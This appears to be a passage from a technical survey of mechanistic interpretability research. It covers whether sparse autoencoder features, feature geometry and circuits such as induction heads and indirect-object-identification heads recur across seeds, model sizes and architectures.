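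The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often the latent fires. Six such statistics together reached 0.869. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m (0.846) as one fitted on Pythia-160m itself (0.852), and reached 0.772 on GPT-2 small after the researchers rescaled the statistics.

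Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected every SAE to find the isolated directions, and crowded regions to leave room for different choices. To check whether crowded latents matched simply because many directions were nearby, they correlated activations. Stable latents and their matches in the other SAEs fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

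Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that a match recovers the same feature and not just any direction in a shared subspace. That seems right for stable latents, but the check covers only those. Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation concerns latents without a match, which could still be different mixtures of the same subspace. The isolation of these latents doesn't rule this out, since 1,600 latents can easily all be far apart in 450 dimensions.

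All three studies of random seeds trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes latents easier to match, so SAEs trained by different teams may agree less than these figures suggest.

### When a sparse description is unique

Disagreement between SAEs would be unavoidable if the activations had several equally good sparse descriptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which there is only one. They assume that a model's activations are exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $M$ features and $z(x)$ lists how active each one is. There are three conditions:

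- At most $K$ features are active on any input.
- For some constant $\gamma > 0$, $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of the spark condition. Two different codes with $K$ active features differ in at most $2K$ entries, so they must produce clearly different activations.
- The features are "rich". For every set of $K$ features, some inputs activate exactly that set, and the strengths vary so freely that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

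Under these conditions, if a dictionary of the same size satisfies the second condition and describes the activations exactly with at most $K$ active features per input, it must be $A$, up to the order of its features. No dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features per input, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

The nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes seems to contradict this, because it describes every shape with one active latent instead of two. This works because the features aren't rich. Colour and shape are either present or absent, so every blue square has the same mixture of "blue" and "square", and all blue squares lie on one line. If the two features varied in strength independently, one direction couldn't describe them all. Whether a large SAE learns real features or combinations of them therefore depends partly on how much the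 features vary in its training data.

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than $M$ and only approximate the activations. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle". Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. An SAE with $m$ latents and a loss close enough to the optimum recovers every feature for which

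$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The proof requires the right sparsity and data in which no feature always accompanies another, although a second version allows for hierarchies such as "music" and "jazz".

If $p_i$ falls with rank $i$ as $i^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha > 1$, the number of features the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, making an SAE four times as large doubles this number but halves it as a share of the SAE's latents. The theorem applies to any SAE with a low enough loss, regardless of seed. So Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs overlap less is compatible with a fixed set of true features, because larger SAEs can share more of these features even as the shared features make up a smaller fraction of their latents.

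Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, which also depend on the data, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. The researchers also found a latent for words beginning with "a" that became less accurate as the SAEs grew, as happens in splitting, but recovered at the largest sizes. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could activate more latents at once, so some splitting may come from limiting active latents too strictly.

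These tests varied the size and the data but not the seed. They also don't prove that the three conditions hold, because other theories could predict a similar overlap. Lim and colleagues' results fit the theory less well. If frequency largely determines which features an SAE recovers, it should predict stability well, but they found that it did only slightly better than chance. Paulo and Belrose likewise found many unmatched latents that fired more often than the average shared latent.

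### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fraction of the data ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it, but only if several conditions hold. These include that the best dictionary is unique and that training gets close to it.

One study compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs trained on fewer tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but they shared few of its latents. The study tested a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token. By Paulo and Belrose's definition of shared latents, it had only 2.2% in common with the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after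 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has settled on its final latents.

A looser measure gave much better results. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings already agreed on the partner of 66.6% of latents. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs find recognisable counterparts early and refine them later, but their examples suggest another explanation. Of the three matched pairs they print, two have the same position in both dictionaries (numbers 2782 and 1507), and the directions in one of those two pairs have an average cosine below 0.2. Shared positions would be very unlikely in dictionaries of at least 16,000 latents unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some latents may have kept the same partner only because their initial weights matched.

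### SAEs trained on random networks

A plausible description is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the SAE latents still received plausible automatic descriptions. Text has its own patterns, and a random network preserves some of them. For example, a latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe whether or not it results from training.

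Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with a randomly initialized GPT-2 and also measured stability. Many latents again got high scores for their descriptions, but few reappeared from one SAE to the next. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. So the text and the SAE training method alone don't explain the agreement between SAEs of the trained GPT-2, and reappearance is a useful check on labels that only look convincing. Reappearance can't show that another model has the same feature, because this test compares SAEs trained on the same network.

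### SAEs for different models

Bricken and colleagues reported similar features in different models. Researchers have since asked whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents match across models better than neurons do, as they should if superposition hides shared features.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tests this first on small networks that compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two networks trained from different seeds mixed their shared features in different ways. Replacing neurons with SAE latents sharply raised the soft-matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

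The same study then compares two ResNet50 image classifiers that differ only in their seeds, and two vision transformers of the same kind. In the transformers, latents matched better than neurons at both layers tested. In ResNet50, they matched better at the deeper layer but worse at the intermediate one, where features may be simple enough for neurons to represent separately. The study also repeats the comparison with untrained SAEs to check whether a larger and sparser code is enough to raise the score.

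They also used linear regression to predict one network's activity from the other's, with mixed results. Latents predicted neurons better than neurons did, but latents predicted latents worse than neurons predicted neurons. They attribute the worse result to the combined reconstruction errors of two SAEs. Seed dependence could produce the same pattern, because a target latent that arose arbitrarily in its SAE's training is hard to predict from any other network. The researchers also acknowledge that an SAE might raise the matching score by constructing new representations instead of uncovering shared ones.

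Any match rate between two models should therefore be compared with the match rate between two SAEs of one model, measured in the same way. If SAEs of model A share 42% of their latents with each other and 38% with SAEs of model B, differences between the SAEs could account for nearly all the missing matches. If they share only 5% with SAEs of model B, the models probably differ. The same comparison is needed when matching a transformer with Mamba, a language model of a different design. Training one dictionary on both models avoids having to match latents between separate dictionaries, but the shared latents may reflect the joint training rather than the models.

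Anyone who wants to reuse one model's feature labels for another can start with latents that reappear in most SAEs of the first model, then look for a highly correlated latent in several SAEs of the second. A search through only one SAE may miss a feature that the second model has.

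## Analogous features: matching the relations between features

Two SAE dictionaries can differ in many individual latents and still arrange the ones they share in the same way. For example, the latents for January, February and March may lie in that order along an arc in two models, even if the arc runs through different dimensions in each. Lan and colleagues call this idea Analogous Feature Universality. It holds that SAEs of different models may learn different features, but the spaces these features span are similar up to a rotation or a comparable transformation.

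The claim that two networks have analogous features is weaker than the claim that their whole dictionaries match, because it covers only the latents that researchers manage to pair. But it is stronger about those latents, because it also requires them to lie in the same positions relative to one another.

### A criterion for "analogous"

In practice, Lan and colleagues call two features analogous if their activations correlate across the two models and the groups they belong to have a statistically significant similarity score. The score compares whole groups, so a pair of features can count as analogous even if their relations to the other features in their groups match poorly.

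They also suggest a formal condition, which they present as tentative:

$$(f \circ g)(x) = (h \circ f)(y),$$

where $f$ maps features of one model to features of the other, and $g$ and $h$ are relations, such as distances, within each model. The idea is that mapping and then relating should give the same result as relating and then mapping. As written, the condition doesn't quite work. If $f$ takes features of the first model, it can't also take $y$, which belongs to the second. And a distance is a number, which $f$ can't map to anything.

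There are two ways to repair it. If the relation is a step from one feature to another, such as "the next month", the condition becomes $f(g(x)) = h(f(x))$. Starting from January in model A, one can step to February and then cross to model B, or cross first and then step, and arrive at the same feature. If the relation is a distance, the condition becomes

$$d_B\big(f(x), f(x')\big) = c\, d_A(x, x')$$

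for every two features $x$ and $x'$ in a chosen set, with one positive scale $c$ for the whole set. A precise definition would also have to specify the set, the tolerance, and whether the distances themselves must agree or only their order. The set matters because any two pairs of features satisfy the distance condition, with $c$ chosen to fit.

Relations also can't always determine which features correspond. If the features for the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle in both models, pairing January with February, February with March and so on preserves every distance, although every pair is wrong. Finding the correct pairs then requires evidence other than geometry.

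### Pairing first, then comparing

Lan and colleagues use activations for this. Their method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Discard doubtful pairs. A pair has to share at least one word among the five tokens that activate each latent most. Latents that respond most to punctuation, spaces or padding drop out, as do pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and cases where several latents chose the same partner.
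3. Reorder the two decoder matrices so that paired latents occupy the same row.
4. Compute SVCCA and RSA on these matrices, then repeat with the rows of one matrix shuffled.

Each row is a latent's decoder direction rather than a shared input, so a high score requires both a sensible pairing of latents and a similar arrangement of their directions.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Lan and colleagues tried only ten random pairings here, too few to establish a p-value below 0.05, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance. They used 100 random pairings for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, and almost all pairs of layers reached p-values of 0.01 or less. The exception was layer 0, which never matched significantly. Middle layers matched best.

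They then looked at groups of latents, each about one subject. GPT-4 proposed keywords for each subject, and the researchers removed ambiguous ones. They put a latent in a group if one of the group's keywords was among the latent's top five tokens. The table shows SVCCA, with the random average in brackets, and RSA for the Pythia models.

| Group | Pythia-70m layer 3 and Pythia-160m layer 5 | RSA for the same layers | Gemma-1-2B layer 12 and Gemma-2-2B layer 14 |
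|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 0.60 (0.12) |

Only the countries group in Gemma failed the test against shuffled pairs (p = 0.07). It had just 21 pairs, and chance scores are higher in small groups, so the failure is weak evidence that the two models arrange countries differently.

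The score of 0.83 for emotions needs caution too. The group contained 24 pairs, and its most common keywords in Pythia-70m were "pain" and "free", which seldom refers to an emotion, with four latents each. Several latents for one word probably lie close together in both models, which would raise the score even if the models did not relate one emotion to another in the same way. The same caution applies to the highest RSA score, 0.76 for the names of months, because that group had 32 pairs for only twelve names.

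### How much the filters decide

The results describe a minority of each dictionary, because typically about 20% of pairs survived the filters. For the two Pythia layers in the table, removing latents that respond to punctuation and the like reduced 32,768 candidates to 8,170, and requiring unique partners left 4,796. In a comparison of layer 25 in Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, 7% survived and the SVCCA score was only 0.3.

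Lan and colleagues reply that they were looking for large subspaces that match and never expected whole dictionaries to. They say they removed punctuation because a token's activations collect information about its neighbours as text passes through a model. One latent might fire on an exclamation mark because a name precedes it, and another because the sentence is about food, so correlation could pair the two by mistake. To test the filter, they trained two SAEs from different seeds on a small model of children's stories. Removing pairs that respond to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. Ambiguous pairs therefore seem to lower the score, and discarding pairs doesn't automatically raise it.

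The requirement that paired latents share a top token is more worrying, and that test doesn't cover it. Two latents that both respond to "love" may have decoder directions related to the model's vector for that word, and even simple word embeddings place related words near each other, so the method might rediscover the geometry of individual words. Shuffling the pairs can't rule this out, because it also destroys the match between words. But layer 0 is closest to the word embeddings and matched worst, which counts against this explanation. A better baseline would be random sets of equally well-correlated pairs, which Lan and colleagues suggest for the subject groups but did not run.

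RSA was far lower than SVCCA almost everywhere, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge suggests a weaker similarity in the distances between features. Part of the gap may come from the geometry of large dictionaries. If decoder directions have length one, the distance between two of them is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Most latents are unrelated and nearly at right angles. For cosines between −0.04 and 0.04, the distance varies only from 1.39 to 1.44, so RSA mostly ranks nearly equal distances. High scores are also easier to get with SVCCA, because it permits stretching as well as rotation. The results are stronger evidence that a linear map relates the two arrangements than that a rotation does.

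As a further control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs of the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs of a copy whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. Only 1% of pairs survived, and both scores were very low. But these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for those in the main Pythia comparison, and SAEs trained on so little data also do badly in other comparisons. Only 2% to 4% of their pairs survived there, and two seeds on the same trained model reached an average SVCCA of just 0.376 at matching layers. The control's SVCCA was lower still, which shows that a trained network's features are arranged differently from a random network's. This doesn't show that training makes two models alike, because only one of the two networks was untrained.

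### Relations between words in 23 models

Lan and colleagues also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which doesn't require a shared tokenizer, but the results were inconsistent. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) avoided this requirement by comparing whole words, averaging the activations of a word's parts if a tokenizer split it. Their 23 models came from six families, including Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma 2 and Pythia. However, they compared activation vectors for words rather than the features inside those vectors.

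They placed about 300 words in the same sentence, such as "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and computed CKA between models from the relations among the words. For most model pairs shown, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching relative depths, with a small drop near the last layers. When they assigned words to sentences at random, so that the words no longer shared a context, agreement between models fell substantially. Agreement between a language model and the static word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe was also much lower, so the models share more than those embeddings capture.

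Context also moves words in similar ways. For about 1,000 words, Hu and colleagues subtracted each word's vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in sentences that draw attention to, say, its category or the feelings it evokes. No single direction could stand for these shifts, since the largest explained only 7% to 15% of their variance. To test whether the shifts are related in the same way in two models, they hid the shifts of a fifth of the words in model B and predicted each one from the other words:

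$$\hat\phi_B(w) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_B(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

Here $\phi_B(w_j)$ is a known shift in B, and $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the shifts of $w$ and $w_j$ in model A. If "fear" shifts much like "grief" and little like "table" in A, the prediction for "fear" in B depends mostly on the shift of "grief" in B. With Qwen2.5-7B as model A, the predictions for Llama 3.1-8B, Ministral 3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were better than chance in both size and direction, but they were close to chance when the similarities were shuffled. This is the best test of analogy in this group of studies, because it uses relations measured in one model to predict shifts in another without fitting a map between the two spaces.

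Hu and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had shifts more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B ($r = 0.78$ for CKA). Model size was a weaker predictor ($r = 0.31$, not significant). But five of the 16 models in this comparison were smaller versions of Qwen2.5, so similarity within the model family may explain part of the trend.

### Days and months

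Sometimes the shared arrangement is visible in a plot. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions from one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and those from another did the same for the months. They count such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, because no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Comparing individual latents could miss the shared circle, since two SAEs may divide it among their latents differently.

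To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10 questions right, about as many as by random guessing. So two models can share an arrangement even when only one of them can do the task it seems suited to.

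It is also unclear whether the models share a circle or only seven points. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday towards Tuesday in Mistral 7B, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

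Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, context mostly shifts the representations of all seven days of the week together and leaves their arrangement intact. They conclude that the days behave like seven separate states. Someone who matches the weekday circles of two models therefore has evidence about seven points, and shouldn't assume that the curve between them represents anything in either model. This may not hold for concepts such as colour, because days of the week are already discrete.

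The arrangement may come from the text the models learned from. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Karkada and colleagues, who found a similar arrangement of months in word2vec embeddings and traced it to a symmetry in language. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. When a table of co-occurrences has this symmetry, its strongest patterns are sine and cosine waves, and plotting the months along one such pair gives a circle. Any model that learns these statistics could end up with the same circle.

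### Numbers

Fu and colleagues show how far such a resemblance can mislead. They took the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers 0 to 999 and measured how strongly they repeat with period $T$, using the Fourier power at frequency $\nu = 1/T$:

$$\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n,m}\langle e(n), e(m)\rangle\cos\big(2\pi\nu(n-m)\big).$$

This depends only on inner products between embeddings, so it summarises the relations between numbers and doesn't change when the embeddings are rotated. Every model trained on natural text, including transformers, Mamba models and GloVe, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The raw counts of numbers in the training text have the same peaks.

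The researchers then trained linear probes to read a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a transformer. They did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, although the researchers had trained it on the same text and its peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's.

A simple example shows how embeddings can have a peak at period 10 even when no probe can read the last digit. Write each number as $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and let its embedding be the single value $Ar + Bm$. The peak depends only on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit, and the spacing between those averages depends only on $A$. If $B$ is much smaller than $A$, numbers with the same last digit bunch together and a probe can separate the groups. If $B = A$, then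 37 and 46 both have the embedding $10A$, and no probe can tell their last digits apart. The peak is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues prove in general that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

Changing the training text could remove one property without the other. When the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random from the same overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers of one text with those of another, breaking the link between the numbers and the surrounding text, the score fell from 85 to 29. The architecture also mattered, because adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, let the LSTM learn separable digits.

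In models trained only on addition, two different optimizers led to the same periods and almost perfect probes when the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three. When the sums were small enough to fit in one token, the periods varied with the optimizer and the seed. Fu and colleagues explain that adding long numbers block by block forces the model to compute remainders, while short sums allow several representations. Two models with matching peaks may therefore still differ in whether a probe for the last digit works at all, and the only way to find out is to train the probe on both.

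## Matching circuits

Comparing circuits has to go beyond which features two models represent and show how each model computes later features from earlier ones. Two circuits are the same if their nodes can be paired so that the connections and each node's causal effect match.

Let $\pi(u)$ be the partner in circuit B of node $u$ in circuit A. The connections match if $u$ feeds into $v$ exactly when $\pi(u)$ feeds into $\pi(v)$. To compare causal effects, researchers use activation patching. They run a model on an input $x$, replace one node's activation with its value on another input $x'$, and record the change in the output, $\Delta(u; x, x')$. The effects match within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

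$$\lvert \Delta_A(u; x, x') - \Delta_B(\pi(u); x, x')\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

for every node and every pair of inputs in a chosen set. Each replacement value comes from the model under test, so no map between the two activation spaces is necessary. But the outputs do have to be on a common scale, such as how strongly each model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one.

People also use "the same circuit" in a stricter and a looser sense. The stricter sense requires the same components, for example the fifth attention head of layer 9 doing the same job in two tasks. It applies only within one network or between networks derived from the same network, because head numbers don't correspond between networks trained from different random seeds. The looser sense requires only a shared motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs. The motif's parts may lie at different depths in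 each network, and three components in one network may do the job of one in another.

### Two circuits for AND

Suppose two networks represent features $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are always 0 or 1 in training, and compute a third feature that is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Network A computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1+f_2-1)$, and network B as $f_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)$. Each uses one ReLU neuron, but B also has a direct connection from $f_1$ to the output.

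| $(f_1, f_2)$ | A | B | A without its ReLU neuron | B without its ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The networks share all three features and give the same output on every training input. But when both input features are at half strength (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 0 and B outputs 0.5, because A returns the amount by which the sum of the two values exceeds 1, while B returns the smaller value.

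Removing the ReLU neuron shows the difference between A and B even on the training inputs. A's neuron fires when both features are present, and it produces the output. B's neuron fires when $f_1$ is present without $f_2$, and it cancels $f_1$. If the label "fires when both features are present" were copied from A's neuron to B's, it would be wrong every time B's neuron fired in training.

### Induction heads

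The best-known circuit that recurs across language models completes repeated patterns. If "Aunt Petra" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Aunt", the circuit raises the probability of "Petra". It consists of two attention heads in different layers. (An attention head chooses which earlier tokens to attend to and copies information from them to the current one.)

1. At the first "Petra", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and records that "Aunt" came before.
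2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, the induction head, looks for a position with the record "Aunt came before" and finds "Petra".
3. The induction head copies "Petra" to the current position, which makes it a more likely next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A single-layer model can't use this mechanism, because the induction head needs the output of the previous-token head.

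Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, just as the models suddenly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of this ability in small models without MLP layers, but mainly correlational evidence for large models.

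"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and make that token more likely as the next output. This definition makes it easy to search many models for induction heads, but it covers only the second head of the circuit. Finding induction heads in two models therefore doesn't establish that the heads get their information in the same way.

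Later work has added causal evidence for somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a pattern-learning task. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before the removal but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

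Training dynamics may partly explain why the circuit recurs. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer learning a minimal version of the task. They proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and observed that only three of those dimensions account for an induction head's emergence. With only three relevant dimensions, runs with different seeds may have few ways to reach another mechanism, at least in this setting.

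### A transformer and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether the circuit also exists in a model without attention heads. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information about earlier tokens in a state that it updates at every token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the three before it. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a text collection.

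The researchers first compared features by training an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent in any layer, measured across a million tokens. They repeated this with a second Pythia model in place of Mamba, and again with a second set of SAEs for the first Pythia model.

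| Comparison | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs for one Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models from different seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and random SAEs | below 0.2 |
| Neurons of Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs | 0.291 |

Two SAEs of the same model already show about three fifths of the gap between 0.681 and a perfect score. Training the model from a new seed lowers the average by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.044. Matched latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba.

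Latents with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a word or punctuation mark. SAEs of untrained networks may well contain such latents too. The random SAEs in the table don't test for this, so the average could overstate what training produced. Pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture, because a low correlation might mean either a missing feature or a complex one.

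They then traced induction in Mamba with path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach the output only along chosen connections. In a sequence A, B, …, A, they replaced B with another token and looked for where this lowered the model's score for B. The running state of layer 17 mattered most. The important information entered this state one token *after* B, where the convolution had combined A and B.

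| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link A to B | A previous-token head copies A to B's position | The convolution combines A and B at the position after B |
| Store the link | At B's position | In the running state of layer 17 |
| Retrieve B | The induction head at the second A attends to B | The second A reads B from the running state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models carry out the same induction algorithm. The models' circuits share a motif but do not match node for node. Changing the input to layer 17's running state at B's position had no substantial effect, although a transformer stores the link there. Changing the layer's input at B's position before the convolution did have an effect, because the convolution passes that information to the next position. To prevent copying by editing the running state's input, a researcher would therefore have to edit it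 one token after B. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in a preliminary look at another task and don't know its cause. They acknowledge that the circuit comparison is qualitative, with no score for how similar the circuits are.

### The same steps in different heads

Researchers have compared more elaborate circuits using a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues described how GPT-2 small does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then reduce the attention that mover heads give to "John", so the mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

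Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all these steps in GPT-2 medium, but negative mover heads, which make the tokens they attend to less likely, played a different role than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names, apparently to hedge the prediction. In GPT-2 medium, one of them attended only to the repeated name and contributed more to the right answer than any other head. Pairing heads by type would match these heads even though they affect the task differently.

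That study mainly tested whether one model uses the same heads for different tasks. In the second task, the prompt lists objects of various colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads that were important in either task, 25 (78%) were important in both. For the colour task, the model used three heads that gather the content of the question, in place of three inhibition heads and the negative mover head.

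GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads were active but suppressed all the colours, including the correct one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence for a shared circuit than the 78% overlap in attention heads, because an explanation from one task correctly predicted the effect of an intervention in another.

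The overlap may have little to do with these two tasks in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Some heads may be necessary for every task. Merullo and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by pointing to a published circuit for comparing numbers, which has almost no heads in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The amount of overlap therefore varies, and a figure such as 78% should be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

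Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main "successor" head (which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost this function while a head six layers deeper gained it. The model's performance remained stable through such changes.

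Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm remained stable by measuring how much each step of the IOI circuit depended on the expected kind of head. They removed the influence of those heads and divided the resulting change by the change from removing everything that could affect the same step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The scores did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

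These results support the view that different components are wired together in the same way, with some exceptions. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in circuits at other model sizes. Larger models also had more nodes in their circuits, so the nodes cannot all be paired one-to-one across models. With a score of 50%, mechanisms other than the expected one may also contribute. Tigges and colleagues caution that all their models come from one family, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

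### Comparisons between model families

Comparisons from 2026 are less encouraging about reusing whole circuits. *What, Where, and How* found that two models of program code had circuits for the same concepts, but those circuits lay at different depths and grew differently from layer to layer. Because the study compared only two models, it can't show whether architecture, data or seed caused the differences.

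*Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by how similarly a model processes them, and got nearly the same groups for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The heads used for all the tasks were in early layers of GPT-2 but in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia. Even apart from this difference in layers, it is doubtful that the two sets of heads match, because in a causal test the Pythia heads had an appreciable effect on only two tasks, and random heads had at least as much effect on those two.

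*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models of about a billion parameters with different architectures use different circuits for tasks that combine several operations. The study didn't test models above 70 billion parameters, but if the same holds at that size, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not carry over to Mistral Large, and each model would need its own analysis. The study also suggests that models of one class may have something in common, such as building these circuits on previous-token heads, even if the details differ.

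*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 52% to 82% structural similarity between modular arithmetic circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. Whether 52% is low depends on how similar two circuits from the same model would be.

### Several circuits in one network

A single network can contain many circuits for the same task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran subgraphs of this network in isolation and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

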